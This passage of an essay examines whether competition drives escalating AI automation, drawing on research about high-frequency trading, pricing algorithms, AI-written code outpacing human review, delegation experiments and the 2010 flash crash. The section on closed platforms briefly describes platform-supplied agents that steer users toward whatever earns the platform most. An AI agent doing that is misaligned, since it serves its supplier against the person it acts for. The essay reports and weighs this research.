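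These figures measure the prize, not what firms spent to win it. Firms spend on things like microwave links, undersea cables and space on the roofs of exchanges, and nobody has added up the total. Some of the prize evidently remains as profit. Six firms won 82 percent of the races, and Aquilina and colleagues believe that a small number of trading firms and other parties to the race share billions of dollars a year, which gives them good reason to defend the present rules. Exchanges also earn money from the race by charging for fast data and for space near their computers. The London data therefore show clearly that outsiders pay for the race, but not that the racers gain nothing.

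### What investors gained from automation

Defenders of automated trading can reply that it has made trading cheaper. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, studied the New York Stock Exchange's switch to automatic price updates in early 2003. Until then, traders known as specialists had published the best available prices by hand. The exchange switched some shares before others, which let the researchers separate the effect of automation from other changes in the market. Spreads between buying and selling prices narrowed after the switch, particularly for large companies.

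Aquilina and colleagues accept that electronic trading has brought clear improvements overall. They add that most of the fall in trading costs seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. That was largely before the window in Budish and colleagues' data shrank from 97 thousandths of a second to 7. Investors saved money when computers replaced people who typed in prices, but there is much less reason to think investors benefit when one computer beats another by ten millionths of a second.

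The waste argument therefore fails for automation in general, because the first round can make a service cheaper or better for everyone. It is much stronger for later rounds, in which rivals who have already automated spend money to outdo each other for the same prize. Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges process orders in batches, for example every tenth of a second, which would keep trading automated but remove the reward for being slightly faster.

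## The case that institutions will adapt and agents will make bargaining easier

Budish and colleagues propose changing exchanges' rules to end a race between trading firms. People who hold the third position expect rule changes like this to keep most contests manageable. They argue that organisations and laws limit how fast anyone can hand decisions to AI, which leaves time to respond. They also argue that AI agents can help rivals make deals that would otherwise be too much trouble to negotiate.

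### AI as a normal technology

The first argument comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet. Its effects can be large, but they depend on how people put it to use, a much slower process than inventing it. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric power. The gains took nearly 40 years, because owners had to redesign their factories around production lines and change how they hired and trained workers.

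Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. They listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as criminal risk scores, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. More complex models can fail in ways that tests miss. A sepsis detection tool built by the health software company Epic did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

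They accept much of the argument for escalation. If a company makes staff approve every action, they write, the staff will end up approving actions without checking them, or a less careful rival will win. But they see this as only one extreme form of oversight. A company can also audit a system before using it, restrict what it has access to, make its actions reversible, and have it alert a person when something looks unusual. Most of these measures add little delay to each decision, so a company that adopts them need not fall behind.

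"AI as Normal Technology" calls arms races an old problem. American steamboat operators, meatpackers and mine owners all neglected safety while other people bore the consequences. The races stopped once regulation made the companies bear them. The paper's modern example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and now leads the field. Cruise, which was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit after neglecting safety.

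That is a small sample, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give a counterexample. TikTok pushed other social media companies to rely more on recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to act, partly because social harm is hard to trace to a particular product. In this respect, many contests in business and politics are closer to social media than to cars. A patient may never learn that software rejected their claim, and nobody can say which post changed a vote. The essay also leaves out military AI, so it does not address Scharre's flash war.

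Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that defenders can use AI. A company can use it to search its own software for flaws, with better access than an attacker has, and fix them first. They would rather improve email filters than try to stop AI models from writing fraudulent emails, because a model often cannot distinguish a fraudster's request from a marketer's.

### How the argument has fared in 2026

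Their more recent work narrows these claims. In *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) point out that the result of a lawsuit often depends on which side has better lawyers. If both sides get AI, each may have to do more work to reach the same result. They call this an arms race and expect it unless the legal system changes. The best-known defenders of the adaptation view therefore agree with Schneier and Sanders about at least one major institution.

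In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published in May, Kapoor and Narayanan reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts that AI's economic effects are slow but thinks its dangers may justify government limits on what companies release. They admit that an attacker can skip the slow process of organisational adoption, that AI may upset the balance between attack and defence, and that schools, hospitals and small agencies are poorly protected. A small propaganda outfit can skip that process too, so slow adoption gives the least protection against people with the fewest procedures to follow.

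They still oppose strict limits on AI models, because freely available models are at most months behind the best ones. They prefer *resilience*, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. For example, governments could help hospitals test their own defences and pay security experts to report flaws.

Progress in AI has made some of their other claims harder to defend. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, they said the field was "nowhere close" to AI that repeatedly improves itself, and that their argument would hold even if such AI arrived. Narayanan was more guarded in a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, and described self-improvement as achievable in the lab. Narayanan said the framework was correct "unless and until" something like self-improvement made AI's future effects very different from its past ones. Narayanan still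 expects limits outside the lab to slow those effects. For example, new medical treatments would need clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years.

In the same talk, Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to the great feats of human scientific creativity. He allowed for a few exceptions in narrow fields, such as the Erdős problems (a collection of questions in mathematics), but each further exception weakens his claim.

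Narayanan expects AI to do best where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics. But in August, he and his co-author published early evidence from two case studies that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research, according to *At a glance*, a list of their essays.

None of this refutes the claim that adoption is slow, which doesn't depend on how capable AI is. Narayanan's talk also supports that claim with evidence that, over about two years, the accuracy of leading models rose sharply while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that always succeeds at the same 70 percent of tasks is useful because a company can give it only those, whereas an agent that might fail at any task 30 percent of the time is much harder to use. But unreliability only holds back people who are harmed by the mistakes. A campaign that sends 10,000 comments to an agency loses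 little if 3,000 of them are garbled.

### Coase and the cost of a deal

The economic argument begins with Ronald Coase, who explained in 1937 that so much work happens inside companies because using a market has *transaction costs*. These include the time it takes to find out prices, negotiate, write a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. Coase later argued that if transaction costs were low enough, a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict privately and both be better off.

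Suppose a bar would earn an extra $100 if a band played until midnight. A neighbour has a right to quiet but would put up with the noise for $70. Any payment between $70 and $100 would leave both better off, with a combined gain of $30. If negotiating takes $50 worth of time, they would lose $20 between them, so they don't make a deal. If AI agents can negotiate it for $1, the two gain $29. At a payment of $85, with the $1 split equally, each is $14.50 better off.

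Now suppose the bar has the right to play. The neighbour would have to offer at least $100 for a quiet night worth only $70, so the band plays and nobody pays. When bargaining is easy, the band plays whoever holds the right, but the neighbour gets money only if the right is legally theirs.

Coase's reasoning also applies to the $1,000 dispute between a customer and a company. If both sides send 50 automated letters, each can expect to gain $250. Both would do better to agree on any split that gives each more than $250, because they would save the $500 they would have spent on letters. But the software makes both settling and fighting cheaper, and each side may hold out for a bigger share. Coase's argument does not show which effect is stronger.

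### Markets built for agents

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), expect AI agents to do much of the work that makes deals expensive. An agent can collect many quotes at once. Because its time costs little, it could start negotiating in January 2026 for a holiday rental in summer 2027. Agents may also avoid mistakes that companies profit from, such as choosing a phone contract that doesn't match how much the customer calls.

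They think the biggest change may come from market designs that ask too much of people. One is *deferred acceptance*, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. In a job market, it works like this:

1. Each worker applies to their favourite employer.
2. Each employer provisionally keeps the best applicants it has room for and rejects the others.
3. Rejected workers apply to their next choice, and an employer can drop someone it was keeping for a better applicant.
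4. The process repeats until no rejected worker has an acceptable employer left to try.

This matching method is stable, meaning that no worker and employer would both prefer each other to the matches they got. Workers gain nothing by lying about their preferences, although employers might. But the method needs full rankings, and nobody has time to rank thousands of jobs. An agent could rank them based on the worker's past choices and a written description of what the worker wants. Each worker would submit only one ranking, so an agent that can write a thousand applications would have no advantage. The ranking may still be wrong, because small errors in describing complicated preferences can add up.

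Agents could also keep secrets that people find hard to keep. A job applicant may avoid asking about maternity leave because she fears the employer will think she plans to take it. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that both sides commit their agents in advance to ask every question the law allows and to disclose only the relevant answers. If every applicant's agent asks about maternity leave, the employer learns nothing about any one applicant from the question. This would ease the problem of hidden information that Hammond and colleagues describe, provided each side can verify that the other's agent follows the rules.

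### Bargaining over everything

*Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, by Séb Krier, extends the idea from markets to politics. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity. In one example, a family has a child with asthma, so its agent sets a high price for diesel trucks that use the street. A delivery truck's agent then either pays the residents this "clean air fee" or chooses another route. In another example, 10,000 people who live near a factory would struggle to organise today, but their agents instantly form a coalition and name a price for accepting more pollution.

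One resident could still block a deal by demanding an absurd sum. Krier's solution is a bargaining club, in which homeowners privately state the least they would accept and software turns their answers into a single offer to the developer. Krier says members would have no reason to exaggerate, because everyone receives the same price and asking too much could prevent the deal.

Members can still gain by exaggerating if their own figures determine the price. Suppose ten homeowners would each accept $10,000 and a developer would pay up to $200,000 in total. If one of them asks for $15,000 and all must get the same, the developer pays $150,000 and each homeowner gets an extra $5,000. Krier also suggests a regular tax on the value owners claim, which would make exaggeration expensive.

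Krier doesn't expect bargaining to replace the state. Courts would still have to enforce the deals, and voters would have to decide who starts with which rights. That starting point matters because a poor farmer may sell the right to clean air cheaply to get some cash. Agents also can't bargain with somebody who wants to release a deadly virus. A foreign government that runs an influence operation to do damage poses a milder version of the same problem, since it may not want any deal that its target could accept.

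### Crowded markets and closed platforms

Shahidi and colleagues are more cautious than their title suggests. If AI lets applicants write tailored cover letters with almost no effort, employers may receive so many that they find it harder to pick the right person. Each applicant acts sensibly but adds to a burden on others. Sellers may also respond to better-informed buyers by making their prices harder to compare. Many economists once expected the internet to make sellers charge similar prices for the same product, but this largely didn't happen.

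One remedy for congestion is to charge those who cause it. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for websites, has introduced "pay-per-crawl", a feature that lets site owners charge AI agents for visiting. Economists call this a *Pigouvian* charge because it makes people pay for the costs they impose on others.

In the $1,000 dispute, adding a $45 charge to each $5 letter would cut the number of letters from 50 a side to 5. Each side would still spend $250, but $225 of that would go to the arbitrator and could pay for reading the letters. The charge would reduce the waste, but it could shut out a customer who doesn't have $250 to spend.

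A more basic problem is who controls the agent. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish "bring-your-own" agents, which users take from site to site, from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its users. A platform's own agent is easy to use and may have better data, but it can steer users towards whatever earns the platform the most. Platforms can also block bring-your-own agents.

In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, a comment on the chapter, the economist David Rothschild writes that the chatbots on companies' websites clearly serve the company, not the customer. Agents that click through websites as a person would are not a lasting alternative, because companies are already restricting them. Rothschild expects people to end up with their own agents, which will deal directly with companies' agents. But big platforms could prevent this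 by refusing to let outside agents communicate with theirs. Transaction costs would then stay high because somebody profits from them, however good the technology becomes.

Rothschild also thinks researchers judge agents too harshly when they compare them with a perfect decision-maker rather than with the person who would otherwise do the job. The comparison should depend on the task, because an agent that suggests three fridges can do less harm than one that buys a fridge.

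### What this side has to show

The Coasean argument depends on agents serving the people they act for. Obadia (2026), in a programme plan for the British research agency ARIA, imagines agents as people's "faithful representatives". Krier expects competition to produce them, because users will abandon an agent that cheats them. But users can do this only if they notice the cheating and have another agent to switch to. Better evidence would be a test in which shopping agents choose the best offer for the customer even when the company supplying the agent would earn more from another offer.

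People also need roughly equal access to good agents. Software is cheap to copy, which should help, but Shahidi and colleagues note that if agents perform better with more computing power, their price could rise with the stakes. Krier replies that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, and proposes vouchers for people who cannot afford an agent. The comparison with phones doesn't cover contests between agents, where even a slightly better agent could decide who wins.

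Finally, governments have to make the rules in time. Narayanan and Kapoor count on slow adoption to give them that time, but governments are slow too. The two concede that resilience requires many public bodies to work together, which the American federal government does badly. As of May 2026, they had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which people on both sides of the debate support.

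## Does competition push people out of decisions?

The escalation argument depends on rivals dropping human approval because being slower would put them at a disadvantage. But people also hand decisions to software because it is cheaper, or because there is more work than they can check. If rivalry is the cause, a rule that binds every competitor at once should help keep people involved, but a company trying to cut costs would drop approval even without rivals.

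### Fast and slow shops

Online shops that compete directly with each other change their prices at very different speeds. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected hourly prices for seven brands of allergy medicine from Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens between April 2018 and October 2019. In their anonymized results, two of the shops changed prices at any hour of the week, a third only in the early morning, and the other two only just after midnight on Sundays.

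The fast retailers reacted to the slow ones. In the three days after a retailer with weekly updates changed a product's price, the fastest retailer changed its own price for that product 13 percent more often than usual, and the second fastest did so 34 percent more often. The fastest retailer was also the cheapest. The same products cost about 10 percent more at the retailer with daily updates and about 30 percent more at the two with weekly updates.

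Brown and MacKay explain this by the slow shop's incentives. Cutting its price attracts customers if its rival's price is fixed for the week, but if the rival will respond within hours, the cut attracts few and makes every sale less profitable. The slow shop therefore keeps its price high, and the fast shop can undercut that price while still charging more than it otherwise would. MacKay and Brown wrote to Britain's competition regulator that slower rivals may "give up" on price competition without any collusion.

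Their simplest model has two shops with no costs. Each sells a quantity equal to 1, minus its own price, plus its rival's price. If the slow shop charges s and the fast shop charges f, the fast shop earns

f × (1 − f + s)

This is highest when f = (1 + s)/2. If both shops set prices at the same moment, each charges 1 and earns 1. If the fast shop can respond at once, the slow shop knows what the response will be and can allow for it. Its own profit becomes

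s × (1 − s + (1 + s)/2)

The slow shop's profit is highest when its price, s, is 1.5, and the fast shop then charges 1.25. The slow shop sells less than before but earns 1.125, while the fast shop earns about 1.56. Both shops earn more than before because their customers pay higher prices.

Brown and MacKay also let the shops choose their speed. In this version, a fast shop can change its price halfway through each period. One shop's profits are then:

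| | Rival is slow | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| This shop is slow | 1 | 1.08 |
| This shop is fast | 1.21 | 1 |

A shop earns more by speeding up if its rival is slow, but by staying slow if its rival is fast. If both are fast, neither can count on responding to the other, and prices fall back to 1. A slow shop with a fast rival loses some customers, but it would lose more money by catching up. This contradicts the claim that rivals have to match each other's speed.

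The result depends on what the software does. If both shops use programs that follow a fixed formula based on the other's price, both can keep prices high even when they are equally fast, so copying a rival's automation may still be profitable. *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay) also finds that a faster firm can push up prices on its own and earn more than it would from full collusion. A slower rival may then get much less of the gain.

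Real retailers may also be slow for other reasons, such as old computer systems or the difficulty of managing stock when prices keep changing. A weekly schedule doesn't show that a person approves the prices. All five retailers appear to use software to change prices, perhaps simply to save money. Large online retailers sell thousands of products, and paying people to reprice them regularly would be extremely expensive even if the retailers had no competitors.

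Brown and MacKay fitted a larger model to the five retailers and estimated that the differences in speed raised average prices by about 5 percent and profits by about 10 percent. All five retailers gained. The estimate is rough, partly because they used Google searches to approximate market shares. But it suggests that the main harm in this market came from weaker competition, not from a race the retailers would have liked to leave.

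### A company with a target

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output by the number of *pull requests* merged into its code. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews first. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. Between early 2025 and the end of the study, the average active developer went from 21 changes a month to 44.

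The company's total number of changes roughly tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that software reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Human reviewers also left written comments on a smaller share of changes, 21 percent by the end compared with 39 percent at first.

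People reviewed more changes in total, but the number of changes grew faster. For every 100 changes at the start, there were about 310 at the end. The number that a person reviewed rose from 89 to about 211, and the number that nobody reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

The company didn't have to undo a larger share of its changes afterwards, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss some defects and outages, as well as code that is hard to maintain. The missing reviews might have caught little, or the damage may take longer to appear.

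The study describes no action by a competitor. Management may have set the target because it feared competitors, but the study has no evidence on that. The immediate cause was that writing code had become much faster and reviewing it had not. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) also suggest that developers turn to AI reviewers because they have more changes to review.

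Human review is also scarce on GitHub, a website where programmers develop software together. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) finds that most AI-generated changes there get no review, and that AI agents dominate the reviews that take place. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that in the public AI projects of 224 organisations, people reviewed about 80 percent of the changes that showed no trace of AI, a rate that held steady from early 2024. The human review rate fell below 30 percent for contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once. But people had reviewed only about half of these contributors' changes even before they had such agents, so the technology explains only part of the gap.

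Human approval of decisions can therefore decline even without competition. This weakens the claim that competition causes the decline, but it is not reassuring, because a truce between competitors would not bring the human reviewers back.

### People who want to keep control

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested how much people hand over to AI when they are free to choose, unlike the software company's engineers, who had a target to meet. In groups of three, 243 volunteers traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players. Players knew only their own values. They took turns proposing a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, which the other two could accept or decline. Players who gained more value earned a larger bonus.

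Each group played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same language model:

- An *adviser* suggested a move, which the player could edit or ignore.
- A *coach* commented on a move that the player had drafted.
- A *delegate* made the move itself, and the player could not veto it.

Players decided on every turn whether to use the AI. When asked afterwards which kind of AI they would choose for another game, 44 percent picked the adviser, 19 percent the delegate, 15 percent the coach and 21 percent none of them.

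Groups did best with the delegate. In an earlier experiment, groups without AI had captured 54 percent of the possible gains from trade. The delegate raised this by about 8 percentage points, compared with 3 for the coach and less than 1 for the adviser. Even the delegate's effect is uncertain. After Zhu and colleagues corrected for testing three kinds of help at once, chance alone would produce a result at least this strong about 10 percent of the time, and the usual limit is 5 percent.

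Zhu and colleagues blame a "human filter". Players altered 29 percent of the offers they requested from the adviser, more often reducing them than increasing them, and mostly ignored the coach. But the adviser's figures don't fit this explanation well. Accepted trades that began with an AI offer were about as valuable, and as common, in the adviser games as in the delegate games. The larger difference was in the offers players made without AI, which were better in the delegate games. Players may have learned from good AI offers, or the better bargainers may have chosen to make their own offers. The AI's suggestions also took about 10 seconds of each 60-second turn to arrive, leaving players less time to consider them.

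The players most relevant to the escalation argument are those who had access to the delegate but never let it make an offer. On average they captured 22 percent of their group's possible gains, compared with 20 percent for those who used it. Again, they may have been better bargainers, but there is no sign that they did worse because others automated. However, the game did not reward speed, and players could refuse any trade that would hurt them, so it was more like the bargaining that Krier and Shahidi's group hope for than a price war.

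### Whether a person still helps

A company might also drop human approval because it makes decisions worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Here g is Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results.

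The result depended on who was better at the task. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One team of researchers ran the same experiment on different tasks:

| Share of correct answers | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
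| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the software. The people judging hotel reviews overruled it in the wrong cases.

Most of that AI was much weaker than today's. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. Again, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. That second gap looks larger than in the 2024 analysis, but the margins of error overlap. Results were better where people and AI did different parts of a job, which suggests that asking people to approve finished decisions may be a poor way to involve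 them.

As AI improves, it will outperform people at more tasks, giving companies a reason to stop requiring human approval even without pressure from rivals. But average accuracy doesn't fully measure the value of that approval. A reviewer who makes a few routine decisions worse but prevents one disaster may be well worth having. Averages also don't show how a person would cope with a rival trying to fool the software.

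### Refusing to delegate

Armies have an unusually strong reason to decide quickly, but some of their advisers still want to keep a person in the most serious decisions. In *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2*, an essay published by the US National Defense University, Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026) propose that software should gather information, interpret it and carry out orders at machine speed. People would set the software's aims and limits, supervise it and make the decision to use force. Handing over that decision would trade accountability for the ability to keep pace with events, which they call "an unacceptable exchange".

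The essay presents personal views, not official policy, and a delay is harder to accept during an attack than in a written proposal. Its proposal also takes people out of most of the process. An officer who sees only what software has selected and interpreted may have little basis for saying no. Still, the proposal shows that an institution can treat one decision differently from the steps around it. He and his colleagues recommend something similar for software companies, which could decide in advance which changes may skip human review and set targets for the quality of review as well as for output.

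Accountability also gives businesses a reason to keep people involved in decisions. Zhu and colleagues point out that if an agent's deal loses money, the blame could fall on the person who used it, the software or its developers. A manager who will have to answer for the result has good reason to approve the deal first.

### When rivalry makes the difference

A simple inequality separates rivalry from the other causes. A company gains from keeping human approval if

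bH > w + d

H is the harm that a person's check prevents on average, and b is the share of that harm the company would bear. The cost of the person's time is w, and d is what the company loses because a rival acts while it waits. Without rivals, d is zero.

Suppose that a check prevents $10 of harm and costs $2 in wages, and that waiting loses $3 of business to a rival.

| Share of harm the company bears | Without rivals | With rivals |
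|---|---|---|
| 100% | keeps the check ($10 > $2) | keeps the check ($10 > $5) |
| 40% | keeps the check ($4 > $2) | drops the check ($4 < $5) |
| 10% | drops the check ($1 < $2) | drops the check ($1 < $5) |

Competition changes the decision only for the company that bears 40 percent of the harm.

A competitor loses a lot by waiting when there is little time to react and the first to act takes most of the reward. Both conditions hold in high-frequency trading, though the batch processing that Budish and colleagues propose would largely remove the reward for being first. The retailers that sold allergy medicine had hours or days to react, and in Brown and MacKay's model the slower retailer profits from its delay, which makes d negative.

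A company bears the smallest share of the harm when the losses fall on people who cannot easily complain or leave, such as a patient whose insurer wrongly rejects a claim. A law could help here even if the companies kept competing. In the example, making every company bear 60 percent of the harm would raise bH to $6, and all three would keep the check. But this works only while the check prevents $10 of harm. If tired reviewers approve whatever they see, or overrule software that is better than they are, H falls towards zero, and making companies pay for their mistakes gives them no reason to keep the reviewers.

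## Do fast interacting systems amplify errors into crises?

When software acts without approval, a mistake continues until something stops it. People who expect escalation fear that rival systems will amplify the mistake before anyone can intervene. Financial markets are a good place to test this fear because exchanges record every trade.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones average of large American companies fell almost 1,000 points within minutes and then rebounded. Staff at the SEC, which regulates American share trading, and the CFTC, which regulates futures, published their reconstruction that September, in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. It centres on the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index and trades electronically on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. In New York time, this is what happened:

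1. At 2:32 p.m., with prices already volatile and buyers growing scarce, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the value of shares it owned. The program aimed to match 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders and other investors bought the first batches. Some of them sold shares or index funds at the same time, which carried the selling from Chicago into the share market.
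3. The high-frequency traders had soon built up about 3,300 contracts, close to the most they usually hold. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them. In those three minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, often with each other.
4. All this trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster.
5. By 2:45:28, the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day.
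6. The exchange's software halted E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to climb.
7. Many individual shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40. By 3:08, most prices were back to normal.

In *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash*, the economist Donald Marron (2010) identifies the loop at the centre of this account, in which selling raised the volume and the higher volume sped up the selling. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas the same company had once taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts using a mix of manual trading and programs that considered price and time as well as volume.

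Duffy (2010) told the Senate on behalf of the exchange's owner that the E-mini fell 12.75 points, a little over 1 percent, on sales of just 1,100 contracts in the half-second before the halt. The fall set off a safeguard against *stop orders*, instructions to sell automatically once a price drops to a chosen level. One stop order can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. During the halt, traders could submit, change or cancel orders, but the exchange carried none out. It then restarted trading with the same kind of auction that opens each trading day. The five-second halt was too short for most people to make a decision, so many of the returning buyers were presumably programs as well.

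The seller still had about 40,000 contracts left at that point. According to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, the firm that drew the regulators' attention kept selling until 2:51, so it sold more than half its order while the market was recovering. The size of the sale cannot explain the crash by itself, because the later sales found enough buyers, unlike the earlier ones.

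The official report did not name the seller, but CNN Money's *SEC CFTC flash crash* (2010) gives the widely reported name, the asset manager Waddell & Reed. The firm had said that it was one of perhaps 250 trading E-minis that day and that it had not meant to disrupt the market. Euromoney's *Circular trading* describes doubts within the industry about the report's "hot potato" explanation, in which high-frequency traders passed contracts among themselves.

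### What the high-frequency traders did

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) used records showing which account made each E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before. It found that high-frequency traders kept to their usual pattern as prices collapsed, so it is unlikely that they set off the crash by suddenly trading differently.

High-frequency traders' usual pattern could still make a fall worse. A traditional market maker cushions the price by buying when others are selling, but these traders tended to buy in the same second that prices rose and sell in the same second that prices fell. On the three ordinary days, the price rose in the second after they were net buyers and stayed higher for another 20 seconds. In a summary for the LSE Business Review, the researchers describe this as market timing, which is "not consistent with traditional market making".

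The traders who made a living as middlemen had little capacity to slow the fall in prices. Their combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, 8 percent of the mutual fund company's order, and no rule in the E-mini market obliged them to keep buying.

High-frequency traders sold a net 2,000 contracts between 2:41 and 2:44, also a small number compared with the 35,000 that the program had sold by the time of the halt. They may have contributed more through their trading volume. They traded about 70 contracts for every one they cut from their holdings, and the program sold faster in response to that activity.

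### When a loop makes an error bigger

A simple equation separates loops that amplify an error from loops that dampen it:

xₙ = kⁿ × x₀

Here x₀ is the original error and xₙ is the size of the reaction after n rounds. The *reaction coefficient*, k, is the size of each reaction compared with the move that provoked it. An error of 1 develops like this:

| k | Reaction after 10 rounds | Reaction after 50 rounds | All moves added together |
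|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | almost 0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 117 | no limit |

When k is below 1, the reactions die out and the moves add up to x₀/(1 − k). They can still do a lot of damage, since a k of 0.9 makes the total ten times as large as the initial error. When k is above 1, the moves grow until something outside the loop stops them, as the Amazon book prices did with a k of about 1.27.

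As with the two booksellers, k for a full round is the product of the rivals' separate coefficients. A program that answers every move with one 1.5 times as big is harmless against a rival with a coefficient of 0.6, because k is 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 and the moves shrink each round. Against a rival with a coefficient of 0.8, k is 1.2 and the moves keep growing.

A reaction can also push the other way, which makes k negative. For example, investors who buy when prices fall might undo half of each drop. Then k is −0.5, and the price soon settles. If they overreact so much that k is below −1, the price swings up and down by growing amounts.

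The equation does not include speed, so running a stable loop faster does not make it unstable. Speed does reduce the time a person has to notice an error and step in. With a k of 1.1, an error takes 49 rounds to grow a hundredfold, which is seven weeks at one round a day but about half a second at 100 rounds a second.

As a rough example, suppose each contract the mutual fund company's program sells changes hands h times within the minute, including the first sale. For each contract sold, the program then sells another 0.09h contracts in the next minute, so k is 0.09h. If each contract changes hands five times, k is 0.45 and the extra selling fades. If it changes hands 12 times, k is 1.08 and the extra selling grows. The tipping point is about 11. Nobody can work out the real value of h from the trading totals, since much of the trading would have happened anyway, but a market full of high-frequency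 traders can pass a contract around far more quickly than people could.

The coefficient k can also change during a crisis. As buyers withdrew on 6 May, each sale moved the price further, which triggered more selling. The five-second halt cut k to zero in one market while buyers returned. It did not directly help the individual shares, which had separate stop orders and had lost buyers too.

### Spikes that last a second

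Smaller crashes happen far more often. The market data firm Nanex counts a price move as extreme if the price goes at least 0.8 percent in one direction within 1.5 seconds, over ten or more trades. *Financial Black Swans Driven by Ultrafast Machine Ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) reports 18,520 such jumps and drops in share prices between January 2006 and February 2011, or about 14 per trading day.

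Johnson and colleagues argue that markets change character at speeds people cannot match. For comparison, ScienceBlog reports, they cite a chess grandmaster, who needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that he is in trouble. The number of events rose sharply as their duration fell below human reaction times. The researchers see this as an abrupt shift from a market of people and machines to one of machines alone, in which programs react to other programs.

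Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, tested that explanation on 5,529 spikes and crashes in large American companies' shares in 2007 and 2008. Programs provoking each other should move the price in many small steps, each from a different order, while one big order should cause most of the move at once. In 57 percent of the crashes and 60 percent of the spikes, a single order moved the price by at least 0.5 percent. In more than 40 percent of all cases, a single order, which a person could have placed, was enough to meet Nanex's 0.8 percent threshold.

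A big order moves the price more when fewer offers are waiting. Goldman Sachs shares had 124 of these events in 2008, while Apple shares had nine. Braun and colleagues found many gaps between the waiting offers for Goldman Sachs and few for Apple.

In *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012), Golub and colleagues blame these crashes on the rules of American share trading. The same share trades on many exchanges, and the rules protect only the best price on each one. Traders can also use an intermarket sweep order, which an exchange can fill without first checking for better prices elsewhere. Such an order can instantly use up all the offers near the current price on one exchange. Golub and colleagues traced about two-thirds of the events they studied to these orders.

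Both studies use data from an earlier stage of automation, and Braun's group had trade times only to the nearest second. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, repeated the work with finer data on 100 heavily traded shares in 2014 and 100 in 2021. The number of events rose from 526 to 1,461. Of the 2021 events, 444 were in American Airlines shares on 28 January, when investors who had bet against certain companies rushed to buy back shares in them, but the other 1,017 are still nearly double the 2014 total. However, the two lists of companies differ and 2021 was an unusual year, so the rise is weak evidence about the effect of automation.

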